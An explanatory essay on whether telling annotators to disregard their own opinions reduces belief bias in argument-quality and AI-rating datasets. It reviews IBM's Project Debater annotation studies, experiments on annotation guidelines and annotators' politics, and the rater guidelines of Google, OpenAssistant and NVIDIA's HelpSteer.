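Teaching critical questions takes time, which is a problem for anyone who needs ratings of thousands of short arguments. Researchers at IBM tried a quicker method and put the stance-neutral instruction in the rating question itself. IBM had built Project Debater, an AI system that debated a champion human debater live. It was developing Speech by Crowd, a service that collects arguments from large audiences, such as a city's residents, and turns the best ones into a speech or summary. IBM needed human ratings to train a model to pick out the best arguments automatically.

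Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, collected 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words on 11 topics, such as gambling and flu vaccination. Annotators answered one yes/no question about each argument. It began "Disregarding your own opinion on the topic" and asked whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument, exactly as written, in a speech for the side it supports. The argument's score was the share of annotators who said yes.

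In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues asked this same question, including the request to answer regardless of personal opinion, about 30,497 arguments on 71 topics. In *Multilingual Argument Mining* (2020), Toledo-Ronen, Orbach and colleagues collected arguments in five other languages and changed the question so that it no longer mentioned the annotator's own opinion. Annotators identified the argument's stance and then decided whether it was a high-quality argument to use "for someone with this stance".

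### Why ask about a friend?

The question about a friend gives raters something else to judge, rather than only asking them to ignore their own opinion. In the larger dataset, one argument for ending racial profiling, that it "unfairly targets minorities and the poor", received the highest possible score. A rater who supports racial profiling may find this unconvincing but can still see that a friend speaking against profiling should use it. The friend has already chosen a side, so recommending the argument doesn't mean agreeing with it.

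This is closer to asking annotators to consider the opposite than to asking them to be fair, because it gives them something specific to imagine. But they still have to predict how well the argument would work in a speech, and their own reaction is the easiest evidence to use. If Edwards and Smith are right that people search for faults in arguments they disagree with, annotators will think of those faults whoever is giving the speech. Some may also be unwilling to help even an imaginary friend argue for something they think is harmful.

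The question also means that the IBM scores measure how useful an argument would be in a speech, which depends on persuasiveness and style as well as the quality of the reasoning. A rousing argument that rests on a false claim might serve a friend better than a sound one full of typos. Toledo and colleagues expected annotators to favour efficient phrasing and penalise typos.

It is unclear how much each of these contributes. Gretz and colleagues had experts rate 100 arguments on ten aspects of quality, using three-point scales. The arguments with the highest and lowest scores differed most in whether they helped to resolve the issue (0.72 points) and how effectively they persuaded (0.64 points). In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), Lauscher, Ng and colleagues trained a model on separate ratings of persuasive effectiveness and logical cogency, then applied it to the IBM arguments. They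 conclude that the IBM scores mostly reflect effectiveness, but the correlations for effectiveness (0.313) and cogency (0.311) are far too close to support that.

An AI company that borrowed the question would face the same problem. Raters who ask themselves whether a response would help someone argue for vouchers may be more willing to reward arguments they disagree with, but they may also reward responses that would persuade an audience despite weak evidence.

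### From ten answers to one score

For the larger dataset, Gretz and colleagues used 600 crowd workers who had agreed well with other annotators on earlier tasks. Ten of them judged each argument, marking whether it supported or opposed the topic and answering the question about the friend. For a fifth of the arguments, the researchers already knew the correct stance and used it as a hidden test. They removed anyone who failed more than 20% of these tests and discarded their answers.

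The researchers then measured how well each remaining annotator agreed with the others on quality, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. An annotator's reliability is their average κ with everyone who judged at least 50 of the same arguments, provided there are at least five such people. More reliable annotators have more influence on an argument's score:

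score = total reliability of annotators who said yes ÷ total reliability of all annotators who answered

Suppose six annotators with a reliability of 0.15 each say yes, and four with a reliability of 0.075 each say no. These numbers are invented, but the average reliability is 0.12, the same as in the real dataset. The score is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, whereas the simple share of yes answers is 0.6.

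The weighting seems to help slightly. When the weighted score and the simple share ranked two arguments differently, new annotators who compared the arguments side by side agreed with the weighted score 59% of the time. But annotators get high reliability scores by agreeing with others, which doesn't make them impartial. Suppose the six who said yes favour the argument's side, the four who said no oppose it, and all ten let their opinions affect their answers. The six have more like-minded colleagues, so they may well have higher reliability scores, and the weighting would then strengthen the majority's opinion. This is most likely to matter if the same annotators are in the majority on many topics, as they could be in a politically unbalanced pool.

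### What a reliability of 0.12 means

Suppose every annotator says yes to 60% of arguments. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time, with both saying yes 36% of the time and both saying no 16%. A κ of 0.12 means that the annotators agree about 58% of the time, so knowing one annotator's answer hardly helps to predict another's. They agreed much more on the stance of the argument, where the average κ was 0.83.

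An average of ten answers is much more dependable than a single answer, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If κ is treated as the correlation between two annotators, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of n annotators:

expected correlation = nκ ÷ [1 + (n − 1)κ]

With a κ of 0.12, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 between groups of five and 0.58 between groups of ten. Gretz and colleagues split the ten answers for each argument into two groups of five and found a correlation of 0.42. The scores therefore contain information, although small differences between them mean little. When two scores differed by 0.25 or less, new annotators preferred the higher-scoring argument only 66% of the time. They always preferred it when the difference was above 0.75, but fewer than 1% of pairs were that far apart.

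None of this shows whether annotators put their opinions aside. They could belong to two equally large camps whose members say yes to 80% of arguments for their own side and 40% of arguments for the other, a belief effect of 40 percentage points. If quality had no influence, two annotators from the same camp would have a κ of about 0.17, and two from opposite camps about −0.17. The average would be close to zero, as with random answers. An average of 0.12 could therefore come from impartial annotators who find quality hard to judge, or from biased annotators who also notice some differences in quality.

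### Stance questions only check reading

The test questions on stance can't detect this bias either. A supporter of racial profiling can correctly mark the argument about minorities as opposing it, then refuse to recommend the argument because they disagree. Their correct answer shows only that they read and understood the argument. Toledo and colleagues likewise take the high agreement on stance only as a sign that annotators had read carefully.

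They also removed annotators who said yes to at least 80% of the quality questions. This catches people who approve of everything, but someone who approves of every argument for their own side and none for the other would say yes about half the time and pass. In the multilingual dataset, annotators were instructed to say yes to only about half of the arguments. About half of the arguments supported each side, so the same biased annotator would have followed that instruction.

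Toledo-Ronen and colleagues added a better check by including test questions on quality. They translated English arguments with clearly high or low scores and used those scores to determine the right answers. A biased annotator should fail if the test includes enough good arguments for the other side. But the right answers came from the annotators who scored the English arguments, so any opinion that most of them shared could have affected the test as well.

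Agreement on quality was much higher in this dataset, with an average κ between 0.24 for Italian and 0.41 for French. The wording was new, but Toledo-Ronen and colleagues think the test questions were probably responsible for the improvement. They had also changed how they recruited annotators and excluded those who said yes too often. In an early Spanish trial, before they introduced these exclusions and the quality tests, κ was 0.04, compared with 0.29 in the final Spanish data.

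For another set of ratings, Toledo and colleagues had annotators compare two arguments and choose the one that most people would prefer. Both arguments were always on the same side, to reduce bias from the annotators' opinions. This probably protects against that bias better than asking annotators to disregard their opinions. If an opponent of a gambling ban marks down every argument for it by the same amount, their choice between two such arguments doesn't change. The average κ for these pairs was 0.42, partly because the researchers had chosen pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2.

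AI companies could also have raters compare responses on the same side of an issue. From these labels, the reward model could learn what makes one case for vouchers better than another, but not directly how a case for vouchers compares with a case against them. The companies would still need another way to make scores comparable across sides.

### Nobody measured what the phrase does

The three IBM papers don't report the annotators' own views on the topics or compare the question with a version that left out the phrase or the friend, so the effect of "disregarding your own opinion" in these datasets is unknown. Edwards and Smith's results make it likely that some bias remained, but they didn't ask participants to imagine helping a friend, though their instructions were very explicit.

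Even without a record of annotators' views, their individual answers could give some indication of whether those views affected their judgements. If the annotators who were most generous to arguments for a gambling ban were also the harshest on arguments against it, their opinions were probably affecting their answers. But according to Romberg and colleagues, the creators of the 2019 dataset didn't share individual annotators' decisions, and nobody can look for this pattern using only the average scores.

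The researchers could have tested the phrase properly by asking annotators for their opinions beforehand and randomly showing half of them the question without it. With 10,000 answers, split evenly between the two versions and between arguments that annotators agreed and disagreed with, the margin of error for the change in the belief effect would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more in practice because each person gives many answers. The larger IBM dataset has about 305,000 answers, so the test would have added very little to the cost. Researchers have since run similar experiments on other annotation guidelines.

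### Splitting quality into smaller questions

An alternative is to replace one broad question with several specific ones. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) did this in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* for GAQCorpus, a collection of 5,285 texts from debate forums, question-and-answer forums and restaurant reviews. Annotators rated each text's cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness (how much it contributes to resolving the issue), and then its overall quality, on five-point scales. The researchers guided them with 11 yes/no questions, such as whether the justifications are relevant to the author's point and whether the argument addresses counterarguments.

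Annotators only had to read these questions, not answer them. In trials, Ng and colleagues found that this made the task seem easier and didn't affect agreement. But nobody can check whether annotators considered the same questions for arguments they liked and disliked. Nor can anyone tell from the ratings whether an annotator gave a low score because a reason was irrelevant or because they disagreed with the conclusion.

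The questions also differ in how much an annotator's opinion can affect the answer. Supporters and opponents of vouchers should usually agree about whether a text responds to a counterargument, but they are less likely to agree about whether its justifications are "acceptable/believable". Another question is whether the target audience would accept the argument, and annotators may answer it by imagining an audience that thinks as they do.

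Crowd workers seem to have barely distinguished between the qualities. On the debate texts, their average ratings of the different qualities correlated at 0.83 to 0.96, while trained linguists separated the qualities more clearly. The correlations could be high because good arguments tend to be good in every respect, or because workers formed a general impression of each argument and used it for every answer. Agreement with the conclusion could be part of that impression.

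Ng and colleagues describe the IBM question as an extreme simplification that doesn't seem to improve agreement, and cite its κ of 0.12. In their own test with 200 arguments, crowd workers' agreement with experts on overall quality was higher, at 0.55 on a similar scale, but this was agreement between the average of ten crowd workers and expert ratings, whereas the IBM figure is for individual annotators. Averaging makes agreement look much better, as the calculation for ten IBM annotators shows. On GAQCorpus's own debate texts, agreement between the crowd's average and the experts' average was only 0.19.

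Some of that disagreement came from the texts. In one post, someone apparently defended censorship by saying that without it, people might challenge "Our Leader's beliefs". Three experts rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2, because one took it literally and another thought the irony made it more effective. Experts also disagreed about arguments on topics they considered trivial, such as whether Batman is better than Superman. Some rated these arguments lower, while others rated them higher because such topics are hard to argue about seriously. So attitudes to a topic can affect ratings even when nobody has a political stake in it.

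Ng and colleagues don't report what the annotators thought about the topics, so their work can't show whether specific questions reduce the belief effect.

### Recording the annotator's politics

El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge or Empower*, made readers' politics part of the measurement instead of asking them to set their views aside. They used a political quiz to choose 12 liberal and 12 conservative annotators in the United States. Three liberals and three conservatives read each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials and reported how it had affected them, from strongly challenging their stance to strongly reinforcing it.

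The researchers then combined the two groups' answers, rating an editorial high in quality if it challenged both groups, or challenged one and reinforced the other, and low in quality if it affected neither. An editorial about police officers who fired 50 rounds and killed an unarmed man was rated high because it challenged conservatives and reinforced liberals. This standard measures persuasive effect, so an editorial with excellent reasoning would score badly if its readers had already heard all the arguments.

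Agreement on an editorial's effect was 0.32 among liberals, 0.29 among conservatives and 0.16 across all annotators, on a scale similar to κ. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an editorial that argues well for a liberal position should reinforce liberals and challenge conservatives. But agreement was still lower across all annotators (0.17) than among liberals (0.30) or conservatives (0.32) when El Baff and colleagues looked only at whether an editorial had any effect. A good editorial could affect both liberals and conservatives, so the different directions of the effect can't explain this gap.

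Similarly, people in the invented IBM example would agree more within their camp than across camps. El Baff and colleagues could find this pattern because they had recorded everyone's politics. Their finding isn't evidence against the IBM question, though, because the editorial annotators had no reason to disregard their views. Politics was also only a rough substitute for their stance on each issue, and the editorials dated from 2005 to 2007, so annotators had to think back to when those issues were current.

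Only 68 of 6,000 answers reported a change of stance. However, 296 editorials reinforced one group's stance without affecting the other's, and for 244 of them that group was liberals. El Baff and colleagues relate this to the newspaper's left-leaning reputation. A dataset that averaged how much readers liked these editorials could easily conflate quality with agreement, especially if most of its annotators were liberal.

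Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, also took account of readers' political and religious ideology, and found that prior beliefs played a bigger role in persuasion than the language used in a debate. This is a problem for any dataset that treats persuasiveness as a property of the text alone. It is also a problem for the IBM question, which doesn't specify who will hear the friend's speech. An argument that suits undecided voters may not suit supporters, so annotators who picture different audiences can disagree without being biased. But the result is about persuasion and doesn't show how strongly ideology would affect people trying to judge only the reasoning.

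### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

The IBM researchers mainly tried to reduce disagreement, by removing unreliable annotators and averaging the remaining ratings. Romberg and colleagues argue for a perspectivist approach, which keeps annotators' differing judgements separate, because argument quality is partly subjective and several ratings may be valid. Averages can hide minority views, and a model trained on them may become outdated if a minority view becomes the majority view. A model that has learned how different people judge an argument could also adapt to different audiences. But only 24 of the 103 datasets Romberg and colleagues reviewed include individual annotators' answers.

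The practical objection is that ranking arguments requires one score for each. Gretz and colleagues combined the yes/no answers for this reason. Training a chatbot creates the same need. If supporters of vouchers prefer one response and opponents prefer the other, the developer still has to decide which one training should encourage, or whether to treat them as equal.

A developer can keep the individual answers and still calculate a single score, so this objection doesn't justify discarding them. Suppose eight supporters and two opponents of vouchers rate a pro-voucher argument, and six of the supporters but neither of the opponents say yes. The share of raters who say yes is 0.6. If the developer gives each camp equal weight, the score is the average of 0.75 and 0, or about 0.38. A developer who kept only the 0.6 couldn't calculate the second score or see that the camps disagreed.

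Keeping the answers still leaves open which disagreements deserve respect. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that not all disagreement comes from subjectivity. If raters accept an irrelevant reason because they like the conclusion, a model that learns to imitate them will learn the bias that the stance-neutral instruction was supposed to remove.

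## Experiments that vary annotation guidelines or annotators' politics

Whether a disagreement between annotators reflects a mistake depends on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines from prescriptive ones. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like a survey. Under a prescriptive guideline, they must all apply one standard, whatever they think. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Annotators who disagree under a descriptive guideline may have different opinions, but disagreement under a prescriptive guideline means that someone has misapplied it or that it is unclear.

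A stance-neutral instruction is prescriptive because it tells raters to leave out their own view. But raters also need to know what to judge by. IBM's "Disregarding your own opinion" question gave annotators only a hypothetical friend's speech as a guide, with no list of what makes an argument good.

Röttger and colleagues compared guidelines by having 60 annotators in the United Kingdom label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 annotators to each version of the task. The posts came from an older dataset, where three annotators had split two to one on each of them, so disagreement was likely.

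| Version | Question | Other instructions | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Disregard your own feelings; detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

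Asking annotators about criteria instead of their feelings made little difference when they had no detailed criteria to apply. Annotators in the control group agreed with each other no more than those in the descriptive group did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that people with little guidance fall back on their own views.

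The experiment can't show whether telling people to disregard their feelings had any effect, because only the group with detailed criteria read that instruction. A fourth group given the instruction and the short definition would have separated its effect from that of the criteria. The IBM annotators, who had no such criteria, had low agreement on quality. This is only weak evidence that the criteria produced most of the effect, because the IBM task was different.

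Detailed criteria are also hard to write. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that annotators have to use their own judgement where a guideline has gaps. A guideline for judging essays on school vouchers would probably have more gaps than one for hate speech.

### Agreement without neutrality

Röttger and colleagues didn't record their annotators' politics. The annotators applied much the same standard (κ = 0.78), but their politics could still have influenced their judgements.

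Raters can agree about an argument's quality because they share an opinion on the issue. Suppose nine out of ten people in a large pool of raters support vouchers and the rest oppose them, and everyone approves every argument for their own side and no others. Two raters picked at random are on the same side 82% of the time, so if half the arguments favour vouchers, κ is 0.64. In a pool split evenly between supporters and opponents, κ would be zero, even though the raters would be just as biased.

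A guideline can also raise agreement among raters with opposing views without reducing the belief effect. In this invented example, half the raters support vouchers and half oppose them, and a new guideline makes everyone better at noticing weak reasons. The table shows how often raters approve each kind of argument.

| | Own side, strong | Own side, weak | Other side, strong | Other side, weak | κ |
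|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.04 |
| New guideline | 90% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 0.36 |

Agreement rises a lot because raters have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. But they are still 20 percentage points more likely to approve an argument from their own side than an equally good one from the other side.

The standard itself may also favour one side. Suppose a guideline counts an argument about vouchers as well supported only when it cites test scores. An argument that vouchers are unfair to the poorest families would then fail however well the writer defended it. Measuring the belief effect wouldn't reveal this problem if all raters applied the guideline perfectly, because supporters and opponents would give identical ratings. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in prescriptive guidelines because other people can read the standard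 and challenge it.

Agreement between people and AI models doesn't prove neutrality either. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how human experts and language models labelled the ideology of political news articles. For both, sentiment towards Democratic figures shifted the labels to the left, and sentiment towards Republican figures shifted them to the right. The paper attributes this to a shared prior about which topics are polarising and in which direction. Some of the shift may be accurate, because an article that praises a Democrat may well lean left. But a company that checks its raters against a language model could take agreement as confirmation when both are relying on the same assumption.

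### Four definitions of an argument

*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested whether differences in how political groups annotate text depend on the guideline they are given. Argument mining is the automatic detection of arguments in text, so the annotators judged whether a sentence contained a claim or an argument, not how good it was.

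The researchers took 600 sentences from an existing collection, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. They recruited 1,013 people in the United States in four groups of similar size (liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men). Each person received one of four guidelines at random and labelled about ten sentences. For each combination of sentence and guideline, one person from each group provided a label, so each sentence received 16 labels.

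The first guideline came from *Annotating Perspectives on Vaccination* (Morante, van Son and colleagues, 2020), which used it on texts from the online vaccination debate. The others came from three 2018 papers, whose first authors were Levy, Stab and Shnarch. Jakobsen and colleagues adapted the wording so that all four would work on single sentences about the two topics. The table shows whether each guideline produced a statistically significant difference between groups in how often they used each label.

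| Guideline | What annotators had to find | Liberals and conservatives | Women and men | Age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Morante) | "claim-like" sentences that express an opinion | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| 2 (Levy) | a "concise statement that directly supports or contests the given Topic" | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | not significant |
| 3 (Stab) | "evidence or reasoning" for or against the topic | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
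| 4 (Shnarch) | evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

Under guidelines 2 to 4, men found more arguments than women, conservatives found more than liberals, and conservative men found the most. Liberals and conservatives each gave about 1,200 yes/no labels per guideline. With that many labels, the p-value for guideline 4 implies a gap of at least about 7 percentage points between the two groups, while a gap below about 4 points wouldn't be significant. So there could still be a small difference under guideline 1. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because each person gave about ten labels and a few people who found arguments unusually often could shift a group's average.

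By this measure, guideline 1 left the least room for annotators' backgrounds to affect their answers. This may be because annotators only had to recognise an opinion. They didn't have to decide whether a sentence supported or opposed anything, or whether it contained enough evidence, and their views on the minimum wage could affect those decisions.

But two groups can find the same number of arguments in different sentences, for example if liberals mostly mark sentences in favour of a higher minimum wage and conservatives mostly mark sentences against it. Agreement between the groups was low under guideline 1. Jakobsen and colleagues also trained a language model on the original labels for the sentence collection and tested it on each group's new labels. Its accuracy score varied by 0.04 between groups under guideline 1, from 0.59 for conservative men to 0.63 for liberal men, and by only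 0.02 under guidelines 2 and 4. These gaps are small, but they don't show that guideline 1 is neutral.

One sentence in the collection predicts that conservatives will "shout back that the idea is a job killer". Under guideline 1, both women marked it as a claim and neither man did. Under guideline 3, the two liberals thought it supported the minimum wage, the conservative man thought it opposed it, and the conservative woman found no argument. Under guideline 4, all four rejected it. The sentence reports what other people will say, and only the requirement for evidence seems to have led the annotators to agree on how to treat it. Each group had only one person, so the differences could just be individual.

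For raters of argument quality, the larger limitation is that the study didn't measure whether annotators' beliefs about a topic affected their labels. Conservative men marked more sentences overall, but nobody asked annotators what they thought about cloning or the minimum wage. Jakobsen and colleagues released their labels with each annotator's background, and the original collection records whether each argument supports or opposes its topic. These data could be used to check whether conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept arguments against the minimum wage, and whether any gap depended on the guideline.

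The study also illustrates how a dataset can reflect one group's reading. Under three of the four guidelines, liberals' labels matched the original ones best. Jakobsen and colleagues infer that the original annotators were probably liberal and mostly women, but this is a guess because they had no record of who those annotators were. Users of the original dataset would likewise have had no way to tell whose reading its labels reflected.

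### What is the party's position?

An annotator's politics may matter less when the question is what a text says. van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested this with 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements by political parties and were asked for the party's position "according to the sentence above", with the options in favour, against, no stance and don't know. They didn't judge disputed facts, although the paper is partly about growing political disagreement over facts.

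The experiment randomly varied whether the sentence named the party or called it "X", and whether it stated a position clearly or left it open. In the American version, the clear sentence on immigration was that Republicans "say immigration should be made more difficult", and the vague one was that they "say many immigrants are crossing our borders". The other American topics were carbon emissions, tax and the military presence in the Pacific. The Dutch version covered immigration, nitrogen emissions, tax and the European Union.

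Participants placed themselves on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. The researchers used experts' ratings of the parties to calculate how far each person was from the party in the sentence. They tested political knowledge with six questions in the Netherlands and three in the United States.

The researchers marked the answers to the vague sentences under two rules. The strict rule counted only "no stance" as correct, because the sentences don't state one. But most people who follow American politics can guess what Republicans mean when they mention immigrants crossing the border. So after registering their plan for the study, the researchers added a lenient rule that accepted "in favour" or "against" for most of the vague sentences.

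Ideological distance made almost no difference overall. In the largest estimate, from the Netherlands under the strict rule, each unit of distance raised the chance of a correct answer by 0.2 percentage points. Almost everyone understood the clear sentences, but the results for the vague ones don't form a consistent pattern. In the Netherlands, people far from the party were about 10 percentage points more likely to be right than people close to it under the strict rule, but in the United States they were about 5 points less likely to be right under the lenient rule. The paper is inconsistent about which of these results supports its hypothesis, so neither is good evidence of bias.

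Hiding the party's name didn't change the effect of ideological distance in either country, but there was hardly any effect to begin with. It did seem to help people stick to the text. In an unplanned analysis, vague sentences lowered the chance of a correct answer by 45 points when the party's name was visible and by 30 points when it was hidden. The share of people who read a position into a vague sentence fell from 85% to 80%.

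These results are compatible with the large belief effects found in experiments on argument quality. Someone who dislikes the Republicans has no reason to deny that they want less immigration, but may well be reluctant to call their argument for it strong. Annotators who read a text correctly, as IBM's test questions on stance require, may still not judge it impartially.

The strict and lenient rules also matter for AI raters. If a response hints at a reason without stating it, a rater who knows the subject may fill the gap and give credit. Guidelines should specify whether raters may do this. Otherwise, two careful raters could disagree because only one gives credit for implied reasons, and a company might mistake their disagreement for political bias.

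### Examples in the instructions

Most guidelines include examples, and annotators may copy unintended features of them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. In the average dataset, about 73% of the examples in the instructions followed the same few word patterns, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. In one dataset about how long events last, every example began with "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although workers could have asked "what is the duration of" or "for how much time".

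Workers might have written such questions without the examples, so Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples. With examples, 68% of the questions about time used "how long", compared with 38% without. For the other dataset, 32% of the questions written with examples asked for a name in the same way as the examples, compared with 8% without. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the differences are large and fit the pattern across the 14 datasets.

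Giving more examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In five datasets, which had relatively many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions. Models can also pick up the pattern. On seven of the datasets, the smaller models that Parmar and colleagues trained only on questions with the pattern averaged 55.9 on new questions of that type and 42.2 on other questions.

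This evidence comes from people writing questions rather than choosing labels, so it is only indirect evidence about raters. Still, examples could mislead raters in a similar way. If a guideline's example of a weak argument supports vouchers and its example of a strong argument opposes them, raters may start to associate support for vouchers with weak reasoning. The guideline's writer can prevent this by including a strong and a weak argument for each side.

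Parmar and colleagues also suggest giving each annotator a different random sample from a large set of examples. A company that records its raters' views could also use this as an experiment. If raters who happened to see more weak examples from one side later gave that side lower scores, the examples would be the likely cause.

### Balancing and training annotators

Researchers can also balance the annotators' politics without changing the guidelines. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a study of regret about COVID-19 vaccination on social media, had one Republican, one Democrat and one Independent label each of 2,000 comments, and used the majority label. This prevents either party from dominating the dataset, but it doesn't make any annotator less biased. When the Republican and the Democrat disagree on a yes/no label, the Independent decides it, and that decision may also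 reflect the Independent's opinions about vaccines.

Balance also doesn't help when annotators have different thresholds for calling an article biased. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) tested how AI-generated labels and explanations influence people who classify political news. Two trained researchers first labelled the 60 articles themselves, and their labels matched the publishers' known leanings for 90% and 82% of the articles. Both chose "Center" too often, and they disagreed with the reference labels mainly about how slanted an article had to be to count as biased, not about which way it leaned. The hardest articles were largely factual but used selective emphasis or suggestive wording. Examples of such borderline cases would probably help annotators more than a reminder to be neutral.

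Training may help people notice slant they would otherwise miss. In 720 comparisons for *Differential Bias* (2022), crowd workers judged which of two texts was more one-sided. They could recognise an extreme imbalance, but recognised subtler ones only after mild training. Since raters have to notice a slant before they can correct for it, a company could first give them a few practice pairs, with texts that lean in both directions.

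## What guidelines for AI and search raters say about personal opinion

According to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), about 16,000 contract workers score Google's search results, and Google uses the scores to test and train its rankings. Google's public manual for these workers, *General Guidelines* (2025), bars them from basing scores on their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". They must follow the manual's instructions and examples unless a task specifies otherwise. They must also represent the "cultural standards" of their rating locale, the place and language they evaluate searches for.

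Google added the ban on personal opinions in December 2019 and, according to Search Engine Land (2019), changed the section's title from "Raters Must Represent the User" to "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale". The passage was the same in Google's *General Guidelines* (2024). According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, Google described the September 2025 edition as a minor update that left its overall guidance unchanged.

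### Speaking for a whole country

A country rarely has a single cultural standard on a topic like school vouchers. Suppose 60% of people in a rating locale support them. If ten raters each answer as the majority would, all ten will prefer a page in favour of vouchers. If they instead gave their own opinions, and those opinions matched the population's, they would split six to four. So the instruction could both remove the raters' own opinions and hide the minority's view. Raters who don't know what most people think may assume that most people agree with them, in which case the instruction won't change their ratings.

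Google's definition of users includes people of all political affiliations, whose needs may differ from the rater's. This suggests that a rater could try to serve both supporters and opponents of a position. Google also wants searches that involve many perspectives to return diverse results.

Under Google's guidelines, a page doesn't lose points simply for taking a side. Search raters score page quality by how well a page achieves its purpose, and Google counts expressing an opinion as a helpful purpose. This makes sense for a search engine, because it can also show pages that take the opposite side. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so its developer has to decide whether that answer may take a side.

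### Guidelines for rating chatbots

In 2022, OpenAI published an early set of instructions for rating AI responses, written for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, and noted whether each one expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. In borderline cases, they had to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That question relies on the rater's own preferences, and a rater who supports vouchers may well prefer to hear that vouchers work.

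*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) includes the OpenAssistant project's guidelines for contributors, who wrote and ranked conversations for an open dataset. Contributors were not to rate or rank replies based on their "personal beliefs". An opinion in a reply was not to affect its rating, provided that the opinion was warranted, fulfilled the user's request and didn't break any other guideline.

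Contributors had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, look up claims, and skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. But people may not feel the need to check claims they already believe, so they may research or skip mainly the replies that conflict with their views.

The project also required the assistant, when asked for its opinion, to give at least two common viewpoints without presenting any as its own. If the user insisted, the assistant had to explain that it had no personal opinions by default. It could not dodge questions or hide facts to support a particular narrative.

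Developers can use the chipmaker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets to train reward models. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor for which more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of responses. The dataset contains 40,476 of these comparisons.

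The guidelines for this larger dataset do not mention the annotator's own opinions. NVIDIA relied on detailed criteria instead. A perfectly correct response contains no false or misleading information and leaves out no necessary details. A perfectly helpful one is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Annotators could check facts with a search engine but could not use chatbots.

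These criteria still leave some room for taste. Annotators could call a response "slightly better" when the difference was "a matter of personal preference". If two responses were otherwise tied, they could choose the one whose level of complexity they preferred. NVIDIA probably meant style, but an annotator who likes a response because it supports vouchers could honestly call that a personal preference.

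The table compares how the three current or recent guidelines deal with disputed topics.

| | Google search | OpenAssistant | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's own opinion | Must not affect ratings | Must not affect ratings or rankings | Not mentioned |
| Text that takes a side | Acceptable purpose for a page | Acceptable if the request calls for it | No separate rule |
| Refusal or evasion | Not applicable to web pages | A fault, unless answering would break a rule | A fault if the refusal is unwarranted |
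| Several views | Wanted across the search results | Required when users ask for the assistant's opinion | Addressing uncertainty is usually better if a question has no definite answer |

### Is the question open?

Raters must decide whether a question has a definite answer before they can apply these rules, and their opinions can affect that decision. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, if a question "cannot be answered definitively", annotators should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty. A rater with no firm view on vouchers would therefore prefer a response that explains why researchers disagree. A committed supporter or opponent may think the evidence clearly favours their side and mark the same response down for missing key information.

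If both sides penalise balance in this way, comparing their average ratings of a balanced response won't reveal a problem, because the two averages could be equally low. A company would have to compare ratings from people who hold strong opinions with ratings from people who don't.

OpenAssistant's rule about uncertain replies has a similar weakness. Contributors had to rank "I don't know" below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. Suppose one reply is that vouchers raise test scores and the other is "I don't know". A contributor who believes the claim about vouchers should rank it first, and one who thinks it is false should rank it second. Both have followed the rule, and their feelings about vouchers may not have affected how they judged the reasoning.

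Refusals raise the same problem. NVIDIA's annotators had to tick a box if a response contained an "unwarranted refusal". When a chatbot declines to say whether vouchers are a good idea, annotators have to decide whether the refusal was warranted, and those who think the answer is obvious are less likely to decide that it was.

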